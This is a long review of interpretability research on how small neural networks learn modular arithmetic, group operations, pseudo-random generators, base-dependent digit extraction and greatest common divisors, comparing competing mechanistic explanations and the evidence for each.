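The formula also doesn't explain why training produces so few frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 at modulus 59. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. At these moduli, the architecture affects the number of frequencies much more than the modulus does.

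The logarithmic curve is also harder to interpret because the researchers changed the training settings along with the modulus. In the networks without attention, they reduced weight decay from 0.005 at modulus 3 to 0.0000005 at modulus 4,999, and always used eight units per number. Training settings alone can change the number of frequencies. But when McCracken and colleagues varied the number of units from 128 to about 8,000, the growth remained logarithmic, so width alone is unlikely to explain the curve.

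The claim that Clock and Pizza networks share the same geometry has been tested much less widely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that units tuned to one frequency produce the Pizza's disc at any modulus of 3 or more, provided each unit shifts both inputs' waves by the same amount. When they checked whether trained networks meet this condition, they tested only modulus 59.

### From addition to multiplication

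In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used all frequencies about equally, rather than a handful. This seemed to be a different kind of solution, but in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that these networks also use a handful of frequencies, with waves that run through the numbers in a different order.

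The new order comes from the powers of a single number, called a generator. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number except 0 appears once, and the power that produces it is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is the same as adding their logarithms modulo 6. Here, a number's logarithm is the power of 3 that equals it modulo 7. For 4 × 5, the logarithms are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The product is therefore 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7. The logarithms wrap round at 6 because there are six nonzero numbers modulo 7. If a network places these numbers on a circle in order of their logarithms, it can multiply them by adding angles.

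A smooth wave in logarithm order looks jagged when the numbers are in their usual order, so it takes many ordinary waves to build. A standard result in number theory shows that, at a prime modulus, the cosine and sine of a logarithm wave together have equal strength at every ordinary frequency except zero. This is the flat spectrum that Furuta and colleagues found.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition, leaving out zero because it has no logarithm. The network grokked after 9,000 to 14,000 passes through the data. Nguyen then analysed it with the numbers in each order:

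| Measurement | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| MLP units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. The task determines the order of the numbers except for the choice of generator, and a different generator only renumbers the frequencies. This matters because a researcher who could reorder the numbers freely could make many networks look simple.

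The account also fits another result from Furuta and colleagues. Transformer layers trained on addition could help a model learn multiplication, and vice versa, but embeddings trained on addition did not help with multiplication. If both tasks add angles, the later layers perform similar computations, while the embeddings must order the numbers differently.

Nguyen found sparse spectra in logarithm order at ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven main frequencies each. At modulus 113, about 80% of random starting points led to this solution. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but the paper doesn't describe what the remaining networks did.

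The evidence that the network depends on these waves is weaker than it is for addition, because Nguyen reports no ablations. A good test would be to remove frequency 47. The four main frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the three even ones give the same score to any two numbers whose logarithms differ by 56. Such numbers always add up to 113, as 5 and 108 do. Of the four, only frequency 47 distinguishes them, so accuracy should fall to about half without it, unless weaker frequencies make up for the loss.

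A composite modulus would be another strong test, because the discrete-log method can't work there in its present form. Modulo 8, the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 all give 1 when squared, so no single number generates the others. Numbers that share a factor with the modulus, such as 2 and 4, have no logarithm. A network that learned the whole multiplication table modulo 8 would need another method for at least part of it.

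### When order matters

Adding or multiplying two numbers gives the same answer in either order, but the order can matter when combining permutations, or rearrangements. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then moving the first letter to the end gives ACB, while doing the two steps in the opposite order gives CBA.

The 120 rearrangements of five items form a group called S5. A group is a set with an operation that combines its members, in which every member can be undone. Numbers under modular addition form a group too. But angles on a single circle can't represent all of S5, because turning a circle by two angles gives the same result in either order, while the order of two rearrangements can matter.

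Some indirect evidence suggests that this difference affects how networks learn. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) fixed the length of the vectors in a transformer's residual stream at 1, so only their directions could carry information. The networks then learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 without the usual grokking delay. On S5 they fitted the training data perfectly, but none generalised in the time allowed. This suggests that multiplication is closer to addition than either is to S5, but the experiment can't show what networks learn without the constraint.

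*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks replace the angles with matrices. The matrices come from a representation, which assigns one to each member of a group so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is highest for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

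For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the Clock score. The Clock would therefore be one case of an algorithm that works for every finite group. But Chughtai and colleagues found mixed evidence for universality. Their networks all used representations from the same family, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

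In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six items, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks check which cosets the answer belongs to and never multiply matrices. For example, all the rearrangements that move an item from place 1 to place 5 form a coset in S5.

A unit can check for this coset by adding two values, one for each rearrangement. The first rearrangement moves the item from place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second must then move it from there to place 5. The first value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the intermediate place. The second value depends on the place from which the second rearrangement moves an item to place 5, and it is the number assigned to that place with its sign reversed. The values cancel exactly when the two places match,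 so any total other than zero shows that the answer is not in the coset. S5 has 25 combinations of starting and final place, and checking all of them identifies the answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. The values of almost all units were nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). To test the cancellation, they reversed the sign of both inputs to the units, which left accuracy at 100%, as their account predicts. Reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They also replaced the ReLU, which discards negative totals, with the absolute value, which makes them positive. This reduced the networks' loss, as expected if any total other than zero means "not in this coset". They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

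They also showed that counting shared cosets can produce output scores that correlate with the diagonal sums. That correlation had been one of the main pieces of evidence for the matrix account, but it can't be used to distinguish that account from coset counting.

### Attempts to settle the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of the units in their networks, but that neither explained how the units work together. One representation of S5 uses 4×4 matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced points on a sphere. A unit measures the position of one rearranged point along a fixed direction. Its value comes from the representation and is the same for every rearrangement that sends the point to the same place. Those rearrangements form a coset.

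This explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned some representations more often than others of the same size. One four-dimensional representation of S5 needs only five points, while another needs at least ten. A complete circuit uses a unit for every ordered pair of points, so the first takes 25 units and the second at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of the real network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

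A proof based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. The calculation took about a third as long as trying every input, so the explanation captured real structure in the weights. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since a better translation into mathematics might succeed. But many of the networks without a useful bound did differ from their explanation, for example by lacking units for some pairs of points.

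They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues got support it only weakly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation, one that can't be split into smaller ones. The proof covers a two-layer network that squares its units' inputs and trains on the entire table, so it doesn't address unseen cases. It shows that each unit measures its matrix along fixed directions, as Wu and colleagues observed, but not that those directions pick out a finite set of shuffled points, the property that produces cosets.

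A 2026 forum post, *How a network learns a finite group*, compares two 104-member groups that have identical tables of diagonal sums but different subgroups. Probes found no information about cosets beyond what the learned representations already contained. This is weak evidence on this question, because the post tests only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same, while the coset circuits in S5 mostly use subgroups that are not normal.

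### What a broader description leaves out

Both sides treat modular addition as a special case of their account. Chughtai and colleagues describe it as matrix multiplication with rotations. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets, but they ran experiments only on modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations.

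A description can fit more networks because it rules out less. McCracken and colleagues set no upper limit on the size of an approximate coset, so even the whole circle counts as one. A unit that follows a wave must be positive on some stretch of the circle, so their theorem that such units respond only on approximate cosets adds little to the finding that the units follow waves. They acknowledge that the proof is simple because the definition is so powerful.

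The rest of the account is easier to refute. Units that didn't follow waves would contradict it, and so would a transformer that needed dozens of frequencies at modulus 113. The logarithmic count already fails for the networks that use every frequency, so McCracken and colleagues limit that claim to networks with a learned embedding or more than one hidden layer.

The broader description predicts less about any particular network. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that cutting a network down to three circles harms a Pizza network but not an ordinary transformer, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem gives no reason to expect that difference.

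*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a stricter standard, under which two explanations are equivalent only if all their possible implementations are equivalent. The template and the Clock are not equivalent by that standard, because a network can fit the template by averaging its inputs, as the Pizza does, without adding their angles.

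## Can one network handle parameter values it was not trained on?

The networks in the last section each worked under a single modulus. Varying the task parameter during training removes that limit. The input can either state the parameter's value or give worked examples. In the second case, the network has to infer the rule from the examples, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

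### Inferring a rule from examples

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on rules of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. The task parameter is the pair (a, b), which has 29 × 29 = 841 possible values. The network is not given a or b. Its input is a sequence of up to 32 triples (x, y, z) that all follow one rule, and it has to predict each z from the triples before it.

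In a smaller case with modulus 7, a = 2 and b = 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The inputs 2 and 5 give 2·2 + 3·5 = 19, which is 5 modulo 7. A network would receive only (1, 2, 1) and (2, 5, 5) and would have to compute the output for a new pair such as (1, 3).

He and colleagues held out some of the rules and also some of the input pairs. Their networks ended training in one of four states:

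| State | New inputs, trained rule | Trained inputs, new rule | New inputs, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises inputs and rules | fails | fails | fails |
| Generalises to inputs only | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Generalises to rules only | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Generalises to both | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Success on new rules depended most on the number of rules in the training data. Six-layer networks began to solve unseen rules when they were trained on at least 256 of the 841 rules. Their accuracy on the training rules fell at the same time, which suggests that they changed method. He et al. think that a network with few rules to learn stores them all and picks the one that fits the examples, but that a network with more rules than it can store has to work out the answer in some other way.

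The errors fit this account. A single example is usually consistent with 29 of the 841 rules. A network that relies on a stored list favours the listed rules that fit the example, and is confidently wrong if the true rule isn't on the list. Networks trained on fewer rules got worse on unseen rules after one example, while those trained on 512 rules did not.

This is the mildest degree of novelty, because nearly every value of a and b occurs in some training rule and only the combination is new. The success also didn't last in six-layer networks trained on 256 rules, where accuracy on unseen rules rose and later fell as memorisation took over again. Networks with two or four layers didn't show this reversal. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in several other settings when the number of training tasks was moderate. An explanation based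 on a network's weights halfway through training may therefore be wrong about the finished network. He and colleagues stopped training early to catch the general solution, and their map of the four states uses the best of three runs.

### Two methods in one network

He and colleagues propose two methods for unseen rules. Ratio Matching looks for an earlier example whose inputs can be multiplied by a single number to give the new ones. In the modulus 7 case, the new pair (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so its answer is three times the earlier answer of 1, or 3. The method doesn't require finding a or b, but it can't handle (1, 3), which is not a multiple of either example.

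Modular Regression combines examples. The pair (1, 3) equals (2, 5) minus (1, 2), so its answer is the difference between their answers, 5 − 1 = 4. The rule gives 2 + 9 = 11, which is also 4 modulo 7.

Ratio Matching and Modular Regression succeed on different inputs. At modulus 29, one example normally lets Ratio Matching answer 29 of the 841 possible inputs, and ten random examples cover only about 29% of them. Modular Regression can answer every input from two examples, provided neither is a multiple of the other.

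He et al. tested every input pair under one unseen rule, a = b = 6. Given one example, networks with two and four layers were right on the inputs that Ratio Matching can solve. Given about ten, the four-layer network was nearly perfect, but the two-layer network was not, and most of its correct answers were still on inputs that Ratio Matching can solve.

The four-layer network changes its method as the input gets longer, although its weights stay the same. A researcher who tested it only on short inputs would have described a procedure that doesn't explain its later answers. Two examples are enough for Modular Regression, but after two examples the network's last layer still picked out inputs by their ratio.

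One attention head arranged pairs of numbers in a circle of circles, ordered by discrete logarithm, as in the multiplication networks that Nguyen studied. This is expected, since both methods multiply. In the last layer of the four-layer network, activations later became similar for inputs with the same value of ax + by. This is consistent with Modular Regression, but similar activations are weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

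### Detecting the change without the answers

In a follow-up, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) looked for a sign of generalisation that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They estimated a distribution over the network's weights, drew several sets of weights from it and compared the predictions.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between these samples. It is high if half of the samples put all their probability on 3 and the other half put it all on 5. If every sample gives 3 and 5 equal probability, the total uncertainty is the same but the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

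With 32 training rules, disagreement made up most of the uncertainty. It dropped sharply at 256 and 512 rules, where the networks also became accurate on unseen rules with familiar inputs. Unseen rules with unseen inputs were harder, and success on them also depended on the share of input pairs used in training and on how Qchohi and Rossi estimated the distribution.

During training, the disagreement peaked before accuracy rose. Qchohi and Rossi derived the same order of events for a much simpler model, Bayesian linear regression. In that model, the disagreement peaks when the error is still almost nine times as large as it is at 95% accuracy. They have no such derivation for transformers.

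A fall in disagreement between the sampled networks' predictions may help researchers decide when to start looking for an algorithm, but it can't identify one. The predictions would also agree if every network used the same shortcut.

### High accuracy from different methods

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen et al., 2025) shows that changing only how training examples are grouped can lead networks to solve the same unseen parameter pairs in different ways. The networks had to infer a and b from examples, then compute b raised to the power aˣ, modulo 59. Training included every value of a and b but only 80% of the pairs.

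In one format, each sequence began with examples of aˣ and of bˣ, followed by examples of the full task. In the other, each sequence contained examples of just one task. Networks trained on either format were highly accurate on unseen pairs, though the first format led to fewer errors. A linear probe could recover the intermediate value aˣ from networks trained on the first format, but did much worse on networks trained on the second.

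Lee and colleagues then took networks trained in the first format and gave them examples of aˣ and bˣ for one pair, followed by the full task for a different pair. Networks trained with four or eight full-task examples per sequence failed, and seeing more examples of the new pair didn't help, so they evidently depended on the earlier examples. A network trained with 16 full-task examples improved slightly, so it probably combined using the earlier examples with learning the full task directly.

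Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) varied the operation itself in *In-Context Algebra*. In each sequence, they assigned symbols at random to the members of a group, so an embedding could not store a symbol's place on a circle. They trained a four-layer transformer on cyclic groups with 3 to 10 members, which work like modular addition, and on the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon. The network was almost perfectly accurate on eight-member groups that it had never seen.

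The network copied earlier answers, mostly with one attention head, including answers for the same two symbols in reverse order. It also recognised the identity, the group member that leaves others unchanged. When combining a member x with a new partner, it ruled out answers already given for x with other partners, because combining x with different members of a group always gives different results. It used these methods rather than Fourier features.

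If the network uses these methods, it should fail where they don't apply. Quasigroups obey the elimination rule but need not have an identity, and magmas need not obey any group rule. The network was less accurate on quasigroups, where it did best on questions that elimination could solve, and its accuracy collapsed on magmas. It also got only about 60% of questions right on tests of associativity, the rule that (xy)z = x(yz). The network could therefore handle unseen groups without having fully learned associativity, which is part of the definition of a group.

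### Predicting random-number generators

Computers often produce random-looking numbers by repeating a fixed calculation. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a, adds c and takes the remainder on division by m:

x → ax + c mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues with 8, because 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. The next number is 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves 11. Here is the whole cycle, read row by row, with each number also in binary:

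| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0001) | 8 (1000) | 11 (1011) | 10 (1010) |
| 5 (0101) | 12 (1100) | 15 (1111) | 14 (1110) |
| 9 (1001) | 0 (0000) | 3 (0011) | 2 (0010) |
| 13 (1101) | 4 (0100) | 7 (0111) | 6 (0110) |

All the numbers in a column share their last two binary digits, and those two rows apart share their last three. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence visits every number below m, the last k binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps. Anyone who looks back 2ᵏ steps can copy them without knowing a or c.

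Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers use this pattern. They first kept the modulus fixed and held out values of a and c. At modulus 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough.

The network's accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each time another digit became available to copy. It attended most strongly to the number 2ᵏ steps back, for the largest k that the sequence so far allowed. When Tao and colleagues blocked attention to all other positions, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

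At this stage, each number was input as an arbitrary token, so the network had to discover the binary digits itself. Its embedding grouped numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two. For moduli with several prime factors, the same idea requires a residue number system. For 7,776 = 2⁵ × 3⁵, this system represents a number by its remainders on division by 32 and 243, as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and then splits those remainders into base-2 and base-3 digits.

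Tao and colleagues describe this as learning to factorise the modulus. With a fixed modulus, that means training has built the factors of one number into the weights, not that the network could factorise another.

### An unseen modulus

A network that has to handle many moduli can't rely on one set of factors. Tao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 128 moduli up to 2,457, leaving out 1,800, 2,048 and 2,352. Blending the answers for neighbouring moduli would help little with these three, although they lie within the trained range. For example, 2,048 is 2¹¹, while 2,047 is 23 × 89 and 2,049 is 3 × 683, so the digits that repeat quickly are completely different.

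Copying could not explain success on the test sequences either, because they didn't repeat within the input. Some training sequences repeated soon enough for the network to copy the previous cycle, and networks learned to do this first. Networks began to predict the test sequences at the same time as they learned the training sequences with long cycles.

Different attention heads in the first layer grouped numbers by different remainders. At modulus 2,352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²), removing the head that grouped them by remainder on division by 14 left the network unable to predict base-7 digits, though it still predicted base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance. At modulus 1,800 (2³ × 3² × 5²), removing a head that grouped numbers by remainder on division by 3 mostly harmed predictions of base-3 digits. The network seems to compute several representations and then use those that suit the modulus.

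To choose between them, the network needs an estimate of the modulus. Another first-layer head attended to the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate because every number is below the modulus. When Tao and colleagues took this head's output from a sequence with modulus 1,024 and patched it into a run with modulus 2,048, the network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Patching other heads never had this effect.

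The estimate need not be exact. In one case the largest number was 2,033 and the network was already copying the last five binary digits, which suggests a modulus divisible by 32. The next multiple of 32 is 2,048, the true modulus. A network could correct its estimate this way, but Tao and colleagues did not trace the step in the weights. They also say that how the network computes the higher digits remains unclear.

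Unseen moduli were much harder than a fixed one:

| | Fixed modulus | Unseen modulus |
|---|---|---|
| Held out of training | a and c | a, c and the modulus |
| Fewest layers that worked | 1 | 3 |
| Largest modulus | 2³², about 4.3 billion | 2¹⁶, or 65,536 |
| Accuracy used to measure the context needed | 100% | 60% |

Each modulus in the fixed-modulus column has its own network. The number of earlier terms these networks needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many earlier terms.

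At these larger sizes, Tao and colleagues wrote each number as a few digits in base 256, lowest digit first, so the input already contained part of the structure that the smaller network had to discover. Among unseen moduli, base 256 worked better for powers of two and base 243 (3⁵) worked better for powers of three. The large unseen-modulus network also trained on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536, so even its hardest tests were only at the edge of the trained range.

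### Scrambled generators

Many practical generators hide these digit patterns. A permuted congruential generator runs the same recurrence on a hidden state, then shifts and mixes the binary digits of each number and outputs only some of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on several such generators with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²². The networks predicted sequences with unseen values of a and c, but the moduli were not held out.

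The number of earlier terms needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 terms for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, networks learned within the training budget only if they also trained on data from smaller moduli or reused weights from a network already trained on smaller moduli.

The embeddings may explain why that help transfers. Some of these generators rotate the binary digits, moving digits from one end of the number to the other. The network grouped numbers by features that rotation doesn't change, such as the lengths of their runs of zeros, so 00001111 and 11000011 belonged to the same group. The same grouping appeared at larger moduli. Accuracy again improved in steps at powers of two. Tao and Barkeshli say there is still no full account of the networks' method.

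### Related moduli learned together

The modulus can also be an input to the network. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer encoder-decoder transformer to compute aᵇ modulo c from a, b and c. The modulus c ranged from 1 to 100, while a and b could be as large as a million.

The network learned some small moduli early and others in sudden groups. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750 (each epoch was 300,000 generated examples), accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% at moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, the only multiples of 23 in the range. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 also improved in groups.

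Such jumps would be surprising if the network had a separate procedure for each modulus. A shared component for 23 would explain them, since a remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainders modulo 2 and 23. The multiples of 39 fit this explanation less well, because 39 is 3 × 13, and a network that built answers from prime factors should have learned 39 as soon as it had learned 3 and 13, without a separate step.

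Even a shared component for 23 might not compute powers in a general way. Apart from a few cases with exponent zero, the answer modulo 23 depends only on a mod 23 and b mod 22. A network that could find those two remainders would therefore need only a table with 23 × 22 = 506 entries. Africa and colleagues looked for patterns such as parity, prime factors and shared multiples in the token embeddings, but found no clear structure after the jump.

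Training included every modulus from 1 to 100, so the experiment doesn't test an unseen value. Leaving out 92 would have been useful because, if the network combined a component for 23 with one for 4, its accuracy at 92 might still rise together with its accuracy at 23.

### Extracting a digit in a chosen base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, had a better-defined algorithm to test. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number N in base B. The input gives N, B and a position D, where position 0 is the last digit. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The digit at position 2 is 0, which the network writes as 00. The general formula is

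⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. This suggests an algorithm in stages. For 255, base 16 and position 1, it would compute 16¹ = 16, divide to get 15.94, round down to 15 and take the remainder on division by 16, which is 15.

The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Each network had to handle all 29 bases with one set of weights. In each run, Darade and Thorat chose 100 numbers and five bases and left the 500 combinations of these numbers and bases out of training. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on these combinations, and two of the three made no mistakes.

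These were new combinations of familiar values, so the score counts against memorisation but not against 29 separate procedures, one for each base.

#### What the probes found

Darade and Thorat then looked for the stages inside the networks. They trained linear probes to recover each quantity in the formula and measured success by R², the share of the variation that a probe accounts for. They also tried to predict the same quantities with a linear formula that used only the raw values of N, B and D:

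| Quantity | Best probe | Raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / Bᴰ, rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The locations looked right too. The probes decoded the power and the quotient most easily at the token for D, in early layers, and the answer most easily near the end of the network, at the position that produces the second digit of the output. These results would have suggested that the network computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output.

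A first reason for doubt was that probes could recover the intermediate quantities from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Much of the probes' success therefore came from the architecture and the way the inputs were written.

#### What the output reads

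To find out what the output positions use, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from those positions to the D token. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it from the third layer on left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it from the second layer on reduced accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore depended most on what they read from the D token in the second layer, before the quotient was easiest to decode.

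They then patched this route by replacing what the output positions read from the D token with the corresponding values from a run on a second input, the donor.

Suppose the original input is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, with answer 15. A donor with N = 700 has answer 11, because the base-16 digits of 700 are 2, 11 and 12. If the route carries the quotient, patching should replace 15.94 with 43.75 and push the answer towards 11. Patching from a donor with N = 255 and D = 2, whose answer is 00, should produce 00 whether the route carries the quotient or only the position.

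Darade and Thorat ran this comparison on many held-out inputs:

| Donor differs in | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The information that the output positions read from the D token therefore depends on D, but not on N or B in any way that affects the answer, whereas a quotient depends on all three. The probes had found information at the D token that the output positions did not use.

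The mismatch also occurs outside arithmetic, and in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, patching the object tokens could change the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the last layers, a probe could easily read the count from those tokens, but patching them had little effect.

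#### Where the calculation might still happen

High accuracy and successful probes together still didn't establish the staged algorithm, because a network using another method could have produced both.

The patching result also covers only one route, from the D token to the output positions. Darade and Thorat searched for other routes and found a sparse circuit that kept about a fifth of the possible connections and still scored 93.4%. In this circuit, N, B and D mostly reached the output positions separately. These connections are enough for most of the performance, but the search does not rule out other sets that would also work.

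The network then combines the three values at the output positions, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how. It could still calculate the power, the quotient and the remainder there, in successive layers. Their result shows that the output doesn't use a quotient from the D token, but it doesn't rule out the formula.

Holding out every example of one base would have been a harder test of whether the networks had a separate procedure for each base. The networks read the base as decimal digits, so base 23 can be written in the input even if no training example used it.

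## What does the choice of number base reveal about networks trained on arithmetic?

Forty-five is written as 45 in base 10, 101101 in base 2 and (1, 15) in base 30, where 15 counts as a single digit. Its factors are the same in all three. Researchers can therefore train a separate network on the same function in each base, changing the notation while the correct answers stay the same. This differs from Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction task, or asking a language model to add in base 8, where the base is part of the question.

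A network that has learned the function independently of notation should do equally well in every base, at least by the end of training. If it does much better in some bases, it may be relying on a property of the numbers that is easier to read from their digits in those bases. But the base also changes the input length and the number of digit symbols, so a fair comparison has to rule these out as causes.

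### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, such as 15 for 45 and 60. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find it. Each network received two numbers between 1 and a million, written in a given base with one token per digit, and wrote its answer in the same base. Charton generated new pairs throughout training from a trillion possible pairs, so memorisation could not explain success on the test pairs.

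Charton measured each network's accuracy on random pairs and also counted how many greatest common divisors (GCDs) from 1 to 100 it got right, using about 1,000 test pairs for each GCD. The two measures can differ greatly because a random pair has GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²). About 61% of pairs have GCD 1, so a network that always answers 1 has about 61% accuracy but gets only one GCD right.

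The best base-30 network had 94.7% accuracy and got 27 divisors right, while the best base-31 network had 61.3% accuracy and got two right. Numbers up to a million have at most five digits in either base, and the two bases have almost the same number of digit symbols, so neither number length nor symbol count explains the gap. Larger networks didn't close it. A base-30 network with under 300,000 weights did about as well as one with 714 million, and in base 31 accuracy was about 61% at every size.

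### Reading divisors from the last digits

The difference is that 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, while 31 is prime. In a base-30 number, every digit except the last contributes a multiple of 30, so the last digit shows whether 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 divides the number. The last two digits do the same for divisors of 900, such as 4, 9 and 25. In base 31, the last digit shows only whether 31 divides the number. Testing for other divisors takes all the digits, though the rule can be simple. For example, a base-31 number is a multiple of 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, as in base 10, but Charton's base-31 networks didn't learn this.

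In base 30, the last digits of 45 and 60 are enough to find their greatest common divisor, 15. The numbers are written (1, 15) and (2, 0), and 15 is the largest divisor of 30 that divides both last digits. In base 10, the same method gives 5, because the last digits, 5 and 0, show that 5 divides both numbers but not that 3 does too.

Charton's networks behaved this way almost without exception. When the right answer was 15, the base-30 network answered 15, the base-10 network answered 5 and the base-2 network answered 1. Charton found three rules that describe the networks' answers:

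- A network gives the same answer to almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.
- The answer is right only if all the prime factors of that divisor also divide the base.
- Otherwise, the network answers with the largest number it has learned that divides the right answer. In base 10, it gives 10 instead of 30 and 2 instead of 14.

Networks learned to recognise multiples of only some powers of the base's prime factors. In base 210, they recognised multiples of 4, which can be identified from the last two digits, but not multiples of 8, which require the last three. This fits the idea that they use the last digits, although Charton studied only the networks' inputs and outputs, not their internal workings.

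The rules also predict accuracy. If a network gets every divisor built from the base's primes right and no others, we can add up the probabilities of those divisors. The total is 6/π² multiplied by p²/(p² − 1) for each prime p that divides the base:

| Base | Primes | Predicted accuracy | Best measured accuracy | Divisors right, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
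| 11 | 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

(Charton uses a different formula for bases with several primes, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and fits less well.)

### Changing the training data

The networks' dependence on the base was partly due to their training data. When Charton chose numbers uniformly up to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so a network almost never saw a pair like 6 and 9. Charton then made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. In a further experiment, Charton also made large divisors more common, with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The number of divisors that the best networks got right rose sharply:

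| Training data | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 2401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13 | 27 | 2 | 14 |
| More small numbers | 48 | 56 | 44 | 73 |
| More small numbers and large divisors | 65 | 72 | 64 | 89 |

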